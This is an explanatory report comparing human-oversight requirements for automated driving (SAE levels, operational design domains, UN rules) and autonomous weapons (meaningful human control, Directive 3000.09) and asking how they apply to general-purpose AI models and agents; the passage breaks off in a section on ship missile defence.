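# Do oversight requirements for self-driving vehicles and autonomous weapons transfer to general-purpose AI models?

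## Human oversight, bounded systems and general-purpose models

Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct or stop an automated system. Many oversight rules were developed for machines with a specific job, such as self-driving cars that carry people along roads or air-defence weapons that intercept incoming missiles. Regulators of these machines specify who must supervise them, under what conditions they may act and what happens when those conditions end.

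General-purpose AI models have no such definite job. They can competently perform many distinct tasks, and companies can build them into many different products. Lawmakers want people to oversee these products too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, makes human oversight a primary means of reducing risk. How much of the older practice can work for general-purpose models is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what "oversight", "model" and "transfer" mean.

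The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions use personal data, defines human oversight fairly strictly. Under the definition in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), at least one person must actively monitor the system, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene. Several people often share this work, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. In its example, a radiologist notices that an AI tool has misread a scan, judges that the error endangers the patient, decides to override the tool and changes the report. A clinical safety officer also looks for patterns across cases, a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it.

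### Three forms of oversight

Oversight usually takes one of three forms. A person approves each action before it takes effect (commonly called "human in the loop"), watches the machine and steps in when something goes wrong (commonly called "human on the loop"), or only sets limits beforehand and leaves the machine to work within them.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the vague loop metaphor with a causal distinction between approval and monitoring. Under approval, the process produces no decision without the person's contribution. Under monitoring, the process runs to its end by default, but the person can prevent, change or override the result. Engineers have long used a scale of automation on which the two are adjacent. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level six the human has a limited time to veto before the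 computer acts. This is only one step on the scale, but it reverses the effect of the human's silence, which prevents the action at level five and allows it at level six.

Monitoring also varies in timing. A supervisor who reads the logs every week can change how the system behaves later, but cannot take back a decision that has already taken effect. Baum and Laux's criterion is whether the person can step in before the output takes effect, regardless of how long the review lasts.

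Anticipatory oversight, as Baum and Laux call it, sets limits in advance on the decisions a system can make. Every designer restricts what a machine can do, so Baum and Laux add conditions that separate this oversight from ordinary design. Someone must set the limits for a live system in a particular setting, and must be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits.

One car can combine all three forms of oversight. If it changes lanes only after the driver confirms, the driver is a gate. If it picks its own route and the driver can overrule it, the driver is a switch. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a person can still shape it in advance by adjusting its sensitivity or trigger distance.

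A person in any of these positions may still not be overseeing the system. Baum and Laux use "overseer" only for someone who has the preparation and opportunity to monitor a system and intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. Someone who clicks "approve" on every output without judging it does not qualify. The EDPS describes a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort people by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's recommendation.

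Sources differ on whether approval or monitoring is the stronger form of oversight. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) assigns approval to medium-risk and high-risk systems and monitoring to low-risk ones. It also uses the term "human in command" for people's ultimate authority over a system, which the European Commission listed alongside approval and monitoring in its 2019 ethics guidelines. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared monitor may protect people better than a perfunctory approver. Their argument is conceptual, not experimental, but it shows why the number of approvals is a poor measure of oversight.

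### Models, deployments and agents

Suppose a city council licenses one general-purpose model to draft letters to residents, screen job applicants, and operate a web browser to buy office supplies.

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks and to be part of many different applications. The Commission distinguishes the model from the systems that companies build with it. Rules for a system depend on the context in which it is used, while rules for a general-purpose model apply regardless of its eventual use.

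A deployment is a particular product or use of a model, with its own users, tools, setting and instructions. The letter-writing service and the screening tool are two deployments, and they need different supervision. An official can read and correct a letter before signing it. A recruiter can decide whom to interview, but by then the tool has already ranked the applicants. The EDPS warns that such recommendations can steer a recruiter's decision without the recruiter noticing.

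The browser deployment is also an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or payment systems. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes an agent as a model that does the planning, together with written instructions, a memory, tools, and controls such as access limits and human approvals. Two agents with the same model can therefore differ greatly in what they can do (their "action-space") and in how freely they can choose their steps (their "autonomy"). An agent with a browser has an especially wide action-space because it can do nearly anything a person could do by clicking and typing. The council could narrow the action-space by restricting the agent's permissions, for instance to certain websites, and reduce its autonomy by giving it a detailed procedure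 to follow.

IMDA lists four degrees of human involvement with agents:

- a person reviews and approves every action;
- a person and the agent work together, with approval at significant steps and the option of taking over at any time;
- a person approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount, or deals with failures;
- a person observes, perhaps by auditing the actions afterwards.

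These degrees mix gates and switches within a single task. IMDA considers continuous oversight of everything agents do impractical at scale, so it recommends that organisations require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and check regularly that the approvals still work. Someone at the council must therefore decide in advance which of the agent's possible actions are high-stakes.

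### What makes a system bounded

A bounded system has a stated task and stated conditions for performing it. For an automated car, these conditions include road type, speed and weather, and engineers call them the "operational design domain". A person or a sensor can tell when the task has gone wrong or the conditions no longer hold, and a named person is responsible for the system.

All four marks appear in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive on weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. AI capabilities must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and testing covers those uses. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or obtain further input from the operator. The directive defines failure as a loss of intended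 functionality or an inability to perform as intended, whether the cause is a coding error, enemy jamming or an unforeseen situation. This definition can be applied only if someone has already decided what the weapon is supposed to do.

The Department of Defense assigns responsibility for approving autonomous weapons to senior officials by title. With some exceptions, mostly for defensive and non-lethal systems, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development, and officials of the same rank must approve it again before it enters service. Because approval covers a weapon for a particular purpose, the department requires a new review if the intended missions, environments or targets later change substantially.

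Specifying the conditions in which a system should operate does not ensure that it stays within them. The EDPS considers it a mistake to assume that automated systems will operate only in predetermined conditions or will hand control to a person in unusual situations. In 2016, a Tesla in Autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. Assigning people to oversee a system is also of little use if they lack the authority to act. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no authority to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

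The council's three deployments have the marks to different degrees. The screening tool has a clear task, but one kind of failure is hard to see. If the tool ranks a good applicant at the bottom, that applicant never reaches an interview, and the recruiter may never learn of the mistake. Staff set the browser agent's task each time they use it, and nobody can list in advance every website it will meet. The model has no single stated task outside a deployment.

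This affects who can oversee a system. In a checklist on human intervention, EDPS (2026) advises organisations to tailor oversight to the context in which they use a system and keep it proportionate to the risk. The council can do this for its own recruitment, but the company that developed the model may not know that the council uses it.

### An early comparison of vehicles and weapons

Vehicles and weapons can both be bounded in this sense, but American policy has treated the human role in them very differently. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) made an early attempt to compare the two in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*. They started from the Pentagon's original 2012 directive and the Department of Transportation's 2018 guidance on automated vehicles, then examined the more detailed military rules and state laws that put those policies into practice.

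In defence they found two strands of control. "Control by design" consists of legal review, testing and training before anyone uses the weapon. The "finger on the button" is an operator's power to end an engagement in progress. The directive gave no specific guidance on how to use this power. In cases of "urgent military operational need", officials could waive the requirements for this power and for testing, leaving only the legal review binding.

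The Department of Transportation no longer assumed that a driver would be human, or that a human would be on board. Among the states, Illinois and Connecticut required a driver in the seat, ready to take over. California accepted an empty seat if a remote operator monitored the car, and Florida and Arizona dropped the requirement for a driver in the vehicle. Firlej and Taeihagh concluded that the states cared mainly about safety and saw the human driver as a rather temporary backup. The Pentagon, at least on paper, wanted weapons designed so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".

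They used this material to build a typology that distinguishes direct from indirect control. Direct control is a person's physical ability to decide or change what a system does. Indirect control works through the system's design and depends on how far people can trust its performance.

| Type of control | Who operates | Who can intervene | Main requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: in the loop | Human | Human | A qualified and active operator | A person driving a car |
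| Direct: on the loop | System | Human | An operator and a manual override | A safety driver in a test vehicle |
| Direct: remote | System or human | Human | A two-way link, monitoring information and a qualified operator | California's remote operators |
| Indirect: by design | System | System or human | Testing, legal compliance, notice of malfunctions and data recording | Testing a weapon before use |
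| Indirect: by "ethical code" | System | System | The same, plus ethical guidelines for developers | Principles for an unavoidable crash |

The typology resembles the three forms of oversight but does not match them exactly. Firlej and Taeihagh define a human in the loop as someone with constant, uninterrupted control, like a driver at the wheel, while Baum and Laux require only that the process cannot finish without the person. The recruiter who must sign off a shortlist is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition but probably not by Firlej and Taeihagh's.

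Classifying by the human's role rather than the machine's degree of autonomy was a sensible choice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by Anduril. It can reportedly carry out an entire mission by itself, but the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive. The same aircraft could fall into different categories depending on its orders.

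The comparison is dated as a guide to present policy. It uses documents from 2012 to 2018, and the Pentagon replaced the directive in 2023. Just Security reports that the White House has since ordered another review, due within 90 days. Firlej and Taeihagh also relied on public documents, although some military rules of engagement are secret. They studied what officials required, but not how well operators carried out those requirements.

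### Three senses of transfer

Saying that an oversight requirement "transfers" from vehicles or weapons to general-purpose models can mean that the same rule applies to both. For example, the Pentagon requires a weapon to stop, or obtain an operator's input, if it cannot finish within its set time and area. The council could impose much the same rule on its browser agent, using a deadline for the time limit and a list of permitted websites for the area. A rule transfers in this sense only if each of its terms has a definite meaning in the new setting.

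Transfer can also mean that a different rule serves the same function. An automated car that cannot continue may make a controlled stop to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. An agent halfway through a purchase has no equivalent safe place to stop, so the council might instead let it fill in the order but not send any payment until an official approves. Anyone who claims this kind of transfer has to identify what the old rule achieves and show that the new one achieves it too. Rules for self-driving cars already vary in this way, since the driver in the seat in Illinois and the remote operator in California are both there to take over the car.

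It may also be that only the vocabulary transfers. "Human in the loop" is probably an example, since it already has several meanings. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, in aviation it means a user who must prevent unintended harm, in the weapons debate a person who authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning people whose interactions help to train a model. The term might cover both a recruiter who confirms a ranking without reading it and an officer who authorises a strike. IMDA likewise calls for "meaningful human control" over agents. That phrase comes from the weapons debate, where it requires that people keep enough understanding of, influence over and responsibility for what a system does. Applying the phrase to office software does not by itself impose the same requirement.

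The question is which of these senses applies to each of the main requirements for self-driving vehicles and autonomous weapons, and whether the answer is the same for a model, a deployment and an agent.

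## The operational design domain in automated driving

Regulators and engineers have defined the limits of automated driving more precisely than those of most other automated tasks. Much of their vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard published by SAE International, an engineering association.

J3016 starts from the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does from moment to moment to operate a vehicle in traffic. The task excludes strategic decisions, according to a guide to the standard's terms from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2018). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles, divides the task by how quickly each part happens. Operational functions, such as steering to stay in a lane, take milliseconds, while tactical functions, such as choosing a lane or overtaking,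 take seconds. Planning the trip and choosing the destination are outside the task, so a person can still decide where a self-driving car goes.

The UN defines the operational design domain (ODD) as "the conditions under which an Automated Driving System feature is designed to operate", according to the text reproduced on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs. The European Commission's definition also covers time of day and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic.

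The UN definition applies to a feature rather than to the whole car. A car may have one feature for motorways and another for car parks, each with its own domain. SAE's levels of automation also apply to features, so a car's level at any moment depends on which feature is switched on.

### How the level decides who supervises

J3016 has six levels, from 0 to 5. They are separate from the older engineering scale, on which a system at level 5 acts only if a human approves and a system at level 6 acts unless a human vetoes.

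| Level | Who performs the driving task | Who must supervise | Who acts when the system fails or leaves its domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver, with sustained help with steering or speed | Driver, throughout | Driver |
| 2 | Driver, with sustained help with both | Driver, throughout | Driver |
| 3 | System | A user who need not watch the road but must respond to a takeover request | User, after the request |
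| 4 | System | Nobody in the vehicle | System |
| 5 | System, with no restriction to a particular domain | Nobody in the vehicle | System |

The largest change in oversight comes between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 driver watches the road the whole time and corrects the system's mistakes, while a level 3 user can stop watching but must remain ready to drive. In SAE's division of roles, which appears in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a level 3 system therefore determines whether it is about to exceed the limits of its domain or has a failure that affects its driving and, if so, issues a "timely request to intervene". The user then takes over and decides whether and how to bring the vehicle to a safe state.

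SAE International calls the response to a failure or a domain exit "fallback" and treats it as a separate ability from driving. A level 3 system can perform the entire driving task within its domain but may be unable to handle every situation in which it has to stop driving. The notes in SAE's *J3016* (2016) require it to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it requests help. Level 4 and 5 systems must be able to perform the fallback themselves.

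Fallback usually ends in what SAE calls a "minimal risk condition". The European Commission defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, and calls the manoeuvre that leads to it a "minimal risk manoeuvre". The newer UN rules use "mitigated risk condition" instead. "Mitigated" is arguably the better word, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is safer than one driving without being able to detect its surroundings, but can still be hit from behind.

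A level describes what the manufacturer expects of the person and the system, and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* cautions that it does not describe how either performs on a given day. If a driver falls asleep while using a level 2 feature, the car remains at level 2 even though nobody is supervising it. The levels cannot settle how reliably people take over when a system prompts them to, which is an empirical question.

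The standard is still changing. SAE issued a new edition, *SAE J3016* (2026), in September, and the UN working group on automated driving has put it on the agenda for a meeting starting in The Hague on 7 December, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Declared conditions and actual conditions

An operational design domain (ODD) is only a manufacturer's statement of the conditions a feature was designed for, so a feature intended for dry motorways in daylight can still encounter fog in a valley or a lane closure missing from its map.

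Whether the system keeps driving depends on its own estimate of the conditions, which can be wrong. If its sensors indicate that the car is inside its domain when it is outside, the system won't request a takeover or make a controlled stop, so this error is more dangerous than a domain exit that the system detects. Wrongly detecting an exit is safer but inconvenient, and users may learn to ignore a system that asks for help too often.

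A proposal for the UN's guidance on automated driving, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, addresses this mismatch. In a passage about features that operate outside their operational design domain (ODD), it replaces "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions", which doesn't imply that anyone broke a rule. A sudden downpour can put a car outside its domain through nobody's fault, whereas a feature that switches on in a downpour its manufacturer excluded has a defect.

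### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems (SAE level 3 and above), one for each of the two treaties under which governments regulate cars. Under the 1958 Agreement, authorities approve a type of vehicle before it is sold and recognise one another's approvals. The 1998 Agreement also accommodates countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

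Twelve parties to the 1998 Agreement, including China, the EU and the United States, established Global Technical Regulation No. 26 by consensus vote, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each party is expected to begin incorporating some or all of such a regulation into national law, or to notify the forum why it cannot. The law firm Sidley Austin writes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least July 2027.

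UN Regulation No. 185, under the 1958 Agreement, is still a draft in December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 and enter into force the same day. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, published at the time of the vote, UN News expected this to take roughly a month, which does not fit the treaty's timetable.

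China has moved faster. On 30 July it published a mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

The two UN texts have closely aligned technical requirements, and under both a manufacturer begins by describing the operational design domain. Under the draft of January 2026, which Sidley describes in detail, the description covers geographical limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and the other road users the system will meet. In May the organisation Sentient Futures proposed that "road user" should include animals, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The working party left the question for a later meeting.

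The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, a set of internal procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the end of the vehicle's life. Internal and external auditors check these procedures periodically. Regulators therefore examine the organisation as well as the car, which makes sense because the car's software will change after the sale.

### The safety case and the tests behind it

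The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. One claim might be that a motorway driving feature stops the vehicle safely when the user fails to respond. The manufacturer would support this by listing the ways the stop could go wrong, describing the design measure that deals with each, and supplying test results for those measures.

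The overall claim is that the system is free from "unreasonable risk". For the EU's rules on fully automated vehicles, the European Commission defined risk as unreasonable if it is higher for occupants and other road users than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain. Without a domain, nobody could say which human drivers to compare the system with. The UN rules use a similar benchmark, a "competent and careful" human driver. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets manufacturers choose how to apply this benchmark, for example by modelling a reference driver or by specifying good driving behaviour, and does not presume either is better.

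With this flexibility, much depends on how competent and demanding the assessors are. Sidley notes that the global regulation has no objective, quantitative performance requirements. It does have broad ones, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Two authorities could read the same safety case and reach different conclusions.

Evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation can cover events that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for on a road, but the manufacturer has to show that the simulator is credible and explain its limits. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or further tests. A domain also helps testers choose what to test. In the European Commission's 2022 regulation, "nominal" scenarios are reasonably foreseeable situations inside the domain, "critical" scenarios include very unlikely conditions and weaknesses in the system,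 and "failure" scenarios begin with a broken component.

The tests do not yet fully match the requirements. In a September 2026 paper, the United Kingdom identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no specific provision for assessment, and assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A clear task and domain also do not make a system's reasoning easier to inspect. Japan has raised concerns about "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. These systems can respond flexibly and rely less on detailed maps, but investigators may struggle to reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of a crash.

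### Behaviour at the edge of the domain

The UN rules separate features that need a user who can resume driving on request ("ADSF-1", roughly equivalent to level 3) from those that don't ("ADSF-2"). *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that a system with the first type must check that the user is ready before it hands over control. If there is no such user, or the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition.

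The handover provisions also need the most revision in the adopted text. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed amendments for a working-group meeting in October. They say the text does not clearly define when a handover initiated by the system begins, and that it could be read as requiring the system to start a handover whenever the user asks, even if the user is not available to drive. Under their amendments, a feature that relies on a user would have to stop the car by itself if there is too little time for a safe handover. The user would also have to be physically in a position to operate the controls, and once the handover starts, the car would have to suspend any entertainment it permits only during automated driving. These are still proposals, and the group that will consider such changes has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

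Canada proposed naming three possible resting positions for the car (in the lane, on the shoulder and in a parking space) and requiring the system to select one instead of merely attempting to reach it. Experts working on the guidance postponed the harder question of stopping places that may have contributed to a later collision. SAE argued in April that both types of feature must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules after leaving their domain, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

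### Monitoring and recording after approval

No set of tests covers every road, so the manufacturer must keep gathering evidence once customers are using the system, a practice called in-service monitoring. The manufacturer investigates safety-relevant events, reports them to the authorities and uses the results to revise its list of hazards and its safety case. If cars keep misjudging wet road markings, for example, the manufacturer might improve the sensors or remove heavy rain from the operational design domain.

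Because learning from crashes alone is slow, the European Commission has presented research on earlier warning signs, based on driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the estimated time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. These are good results, but the data came from human drivers, and an automated system may make different mistakes.

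Each vehicle must also carry a data storage system that records safety-relevant information about the automated driving. Draft guidance would let people see on the vehicle's display when a feature was switched on or off, which matters when a driver and a manufacturer disagree about who was driving. A May amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) set image recording to run from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it.

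### The rules for driver assistance

A different regulation, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers "driver control assistance systems", which SAE would place at level 2. These systems can steer, control speed and begin some manoeuvres themselves, but the driver remains responsible throughout and must permanently monitor both the road and the system.

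Driver assistance systems also have limits, which the regulation calls "system boundaries" instead of an ODD. These are the verifiable or measurable conditions within which the manufacturer designed the system to assist the driver. An automated driving system must manage every situation reasonably expected within its ODD without the driver's help, but an assistance system is not required to do so even within its boundaries, and it may fail to recognise some conditions altogether. UNECE accepts, for instance, that an assistance system may not comply fully with every country's traffic rules, because it assumes the driver will stay involved and compensate.

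This arrangement depends on the driver paying attention. The main threat, which UNECE acknowledges, is that drivers will trust a better system more and may watch the road less closely. The system must therefore check for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both. If the driver ignores its warnings, the system must bring the car to a complete stop. It cannot directly detect a driver who is looking at the road while thinking about something else.

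Under both sets of rules, a car can stop because a person did not respond, but the person's duty differs. The driver of an assisted car has already failed to supervise when the warnings begin, whereas the user of a level 3 feature has done nothing wrong before the takeover request arrives.

### Help from outside the vehicle

Even when nobody in the vehicle has to supervise, someone elsewhere may be involved. A UK paper for the October meeting distinguishes four kinds of remote support. In remote driving, a person performs the driving task from a distance. In remote assistance, the person supplies information while the system continues to drive, for example by confirming that a blocked lane is closed. Remote fleet management involves only observation, and remote termination disables a feature until someone lifts the restriction.

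The European Commission's 2022 regulation allows a "remote intervention operator" to request a minimal risk manoeuvre or to confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is stationary, but prohibits the operator from driving. This role is narrower than remote control in Firlej and Taeihagh's typology, where a distant person could operate the vehicle. Remote support also depends on a connection that can fail. The UK paper suggests possible new requirements for how a system should perform when expected support does not arrive.

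### A motorway feature in heavy rain

Suppose a level 3 feature's declared domain is motorway driving at up to 130 km/h without heavy rain. The car is travelling at 130 km/h, and the person in the driver's seat is watching a film when a storm begins.

The system must first detect that the conditions are changing. "Heavy rain" is too vague for software, so the manufacturer has to define it by something measurable, such as how far the cameras can see. The end of a motorway is easier to handle because a map can show it kilometres ahead, whereas rain may start with almost no warning.

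The system then prompts the user to take over and continues driving while it waits. A ten-second notice period is generally associated with UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule on automated lane keeping, and is a reasonable assumption here. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 36.1 metres per second, or 361 metres in ten seconds. Each extra second the system takes to recognise the rain adds about 36 metres.

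Unless the system detects the rain at least that far ahead, the car drives part of this distance in conditions that its manufacturer excluded. The feature therefore needs to be able to control the car outside its declared domain until someone takes over or the car stops. A manufacturer that sets the domain's limit exactly where the sensors stop working leaves no margin for the handover.

If the user does not respond, the car begins to stop. The May amendment to the UN draft lists a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared in a table entry on fallback. Braking at that rate from 130 km/h takes about nine seconds and 163 metres (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration). Including the roughly 10 seconds between the takeover request and the start of braking, the car travels about 524 metres in 19 seconds. If a wet road halves the braking rate, the braking distance doubles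 to 326 metres.

The system can shorten the distance the car travels by slowing down while it waits. If it reduces speed steadily to 80 km/h over the ten seconds, the car covers 292 metres in that time and needs another 62 to stop, a total of about 354 metres. But slowing sharply in a storm may surprise the driver behind, and stopping in a traffic lane creates a new hazard. Reaching the shoulder would be safer if the sensors still work well enough for the car to change lanes.

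A level 4 feature could slow down as soon as it detected the rain and perform the fallback itself, without waiting for the user. If its designers had given it a domain that permits heavy rain at lower speeds, it could continue at 80 km/h. Under the European Commission's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, a vehicle with both manual and automated modes may switch between them only at a standstill, which avoids a handover while the vehicle is moving.

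## Human control over autonomous weapons

Vehicle regulators try to prevent harm, but autonomous weapons are designed to cause it, so governments and campaigners have argued mainly about how much a person must know and decide before the weapon uses force. Much of the argument concerns the phrase "meaningful human control".

### The origins of meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 first used the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on UK policy, according to Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). The group, named after a treaty provision on the legal review of new weapons, wanted people to control individual attacks. This was a demanding position. Under a looser standard, a government could say that people controlled a weapon merely because they had built it or had ordered the campaign in which it was used. In 2014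 the phrase was a major theme at the first UN talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers.

Horowitz and Scharre compared what advocates of "meaningful human control" had said with how armed forces already used weapons. They concluded that such control has three components. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. The operators also know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. Finally, designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators are properly trained.

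Horowitz and Scharre think any usable definition of meaningful human control has to account for the ways people have used weapons so far. One of their examples is a fighter pilot who has a few seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy aircraft too far away to see. They count this as meaningful control, although the pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers, and computers then guide the missile.

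In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) are more cautious about existing practice. They leave open how far it should set the standard, because people already have only limited control over some weapons. Their briefing paper for CCW delegates (Moyes was managing partner of Article 36) starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any substantive sense.

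From these premises Roff and Moyes derive four elements of control:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context;
- timely human action, with the potential to intervene in time;
- accountability to a certain standard.

Roff and Moyes argue that even a reliable weapon becomes harder to predict when it is used in a complex environment, over a wide area or for a long time. Designers therefore have to provide guidance and constraints on where people may use it.

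Like Article 36, Roff and Moyes apply the requirement of human control to each attack. A general's approval of a whole operation does not satisfy it, and a weapon may not move from one attack to another without a human order. But a single attack can involve several uses of force against several targets, and nobody has settled how far apart those targets may be in distance or time. Counting an autonomous weapon's hunt for one class of vehicle across a province as a single attack would stretch the concept considerably. Roff and Moyes want the requirement to prevent this. Their approach is somewhat circular, because the requirement applies to each attack, while the size of an attack depends on how much a commander can control.

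Advocates also disagree about whether meaningful human control is a new legal rule. Horowitz and Scharre describe one school that treats it as a principle of weapon design and use that helps armed forces comply with the existing laws of war. The other, "maximalist" school would prohibit a weapon that lacked such control even if it could comply with those laws. One argument for going beyond existing law is accountability. If a weapon malfunctions and selects the wrong target, perhaps nobody will answer for the deaths, because the people who built and launched it did not choose that target. Another argument is that weighing civilian lives against military advantage is a moral judgment that people should make themselves, even if a machine could reach the same result.

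### The American standard

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on these weapons, the United States said that "appropriate" is a flexible term with no fixed level for every situation, and that human judgment over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon. An officer who switches on an automatic defence system could therefore meet the standard without deciding on each shot.

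| Stage | Roff and Moyes | Horowitz and Scharre | Directive 3000.09 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an attack | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology, with constraints on where people may use it | Design, testing and training for effective control | Legal review, testing, training and, for most autonomous weapons, two rounds of senior approval |
| During an attack | A commander's judgment on each attack, with the potential for timely intervention | A conscious decision, with enough information to ensure that it is lawful | Appropriate human judgment; the weapon stops or seeks an operator's input if it cannot finish within the intended time and area |
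| After an attack | Identifiable people who face consequences for action or inaction | Operators who remain legally accountable because they made informed decisions | Little that is specific to autonomy; accountability rests mainly on existing military law |

The largest difference is in the middle row. Roff and Moyes call for a human judgment on every attack, whereas the directive limits how many engagements one judgment may cover only indirectly, through its time and area limits. But the directive assigns approval to particular officials, and neither paper offers anything as concrete.

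The Pentagon kept the phrase about human judgment when it replaced the directive in 2023. The deadline for the review the White House ordered this year has now passed, so the wording may not last.

### Limits set before an attack

Many weapons act too fast for anyone to approve each step, or lose contact with their operators after launch. People control these weapons mostly by setting limits beforehand, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons agreed in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations.

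The type of target matters most when a weapon has to recognise it without human help. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. A farmhouse becomes a military objective only if, say, soldiers are firing from it, and stops being one when they leave. Developers can train software to recognise a tank by its appearance, but the farmhouse's status depends on facts that can change within minutes. A person's status can also change without a change in appearance, since a soldier who surrenders becomes protected from attack while wearing the same uniform.

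Limits on a weapon's search area and duration keep the commander's information useful. In a town with 3,000 residents per square kilometre, a search radius of one kilometre takes in about 9,400 people, and a radius of two kilometres takes in about 37,700. A longer search also makes the commander's information less useful, because a street that was empty at launch may be full when a market opens.

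A cap on the number of engagements limits the damage from a repeated error. If the software mistakes a type of bus for a military truck, a weapon allowed one attack can make that mistake only once, while a swarm allowed 20 might make it 20 times. Commanders can also confine a weapon to places without civilians, such as a stretch of open sea.

Together these limits resemble a vehicle's operational design domain. Both state in advance conditions that can be tested, and both raise the question of what the machine does when those conditions no longer hold. But a manufacturer declares a domain once for a driving feature, whereas a commander may set a weapon's limits afresh for every mission, within the range that the designers tested. An enemy also has strong reason to jam a weapon's navigation or disguise a target, whereas drivers rarely try to trick a self-driving car about where it is. A weapon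 may therefore leave its limits without detecting it.

An attack can be unlawful even if the weapon stays within its operating limits. A self-driving car may drive on a dry motorway in daylight if those are its declared conditions. But attacking a tank inside a weapon's permitted area is still unlawful if the expected harm to nearby civilians would be excessive relative to the value of destroying that particular tank. A vehicle's operational design domain includes no comparable judgment, although some researchers have proposed a "moral" operational design domain that would.

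### A ship's missile defence and a munition over a town

A ship may use automatic guns and interceptors against incoming missiles. A missile that appears 15 kilometres away and flies at 900 metres per second will arrive in about 17 seconds. If an officer needs ten seconds to examine and approve the response, the missile will travel nine kilometres in that time. If several missiles came at once, the officer would not have time to approve each response individually.

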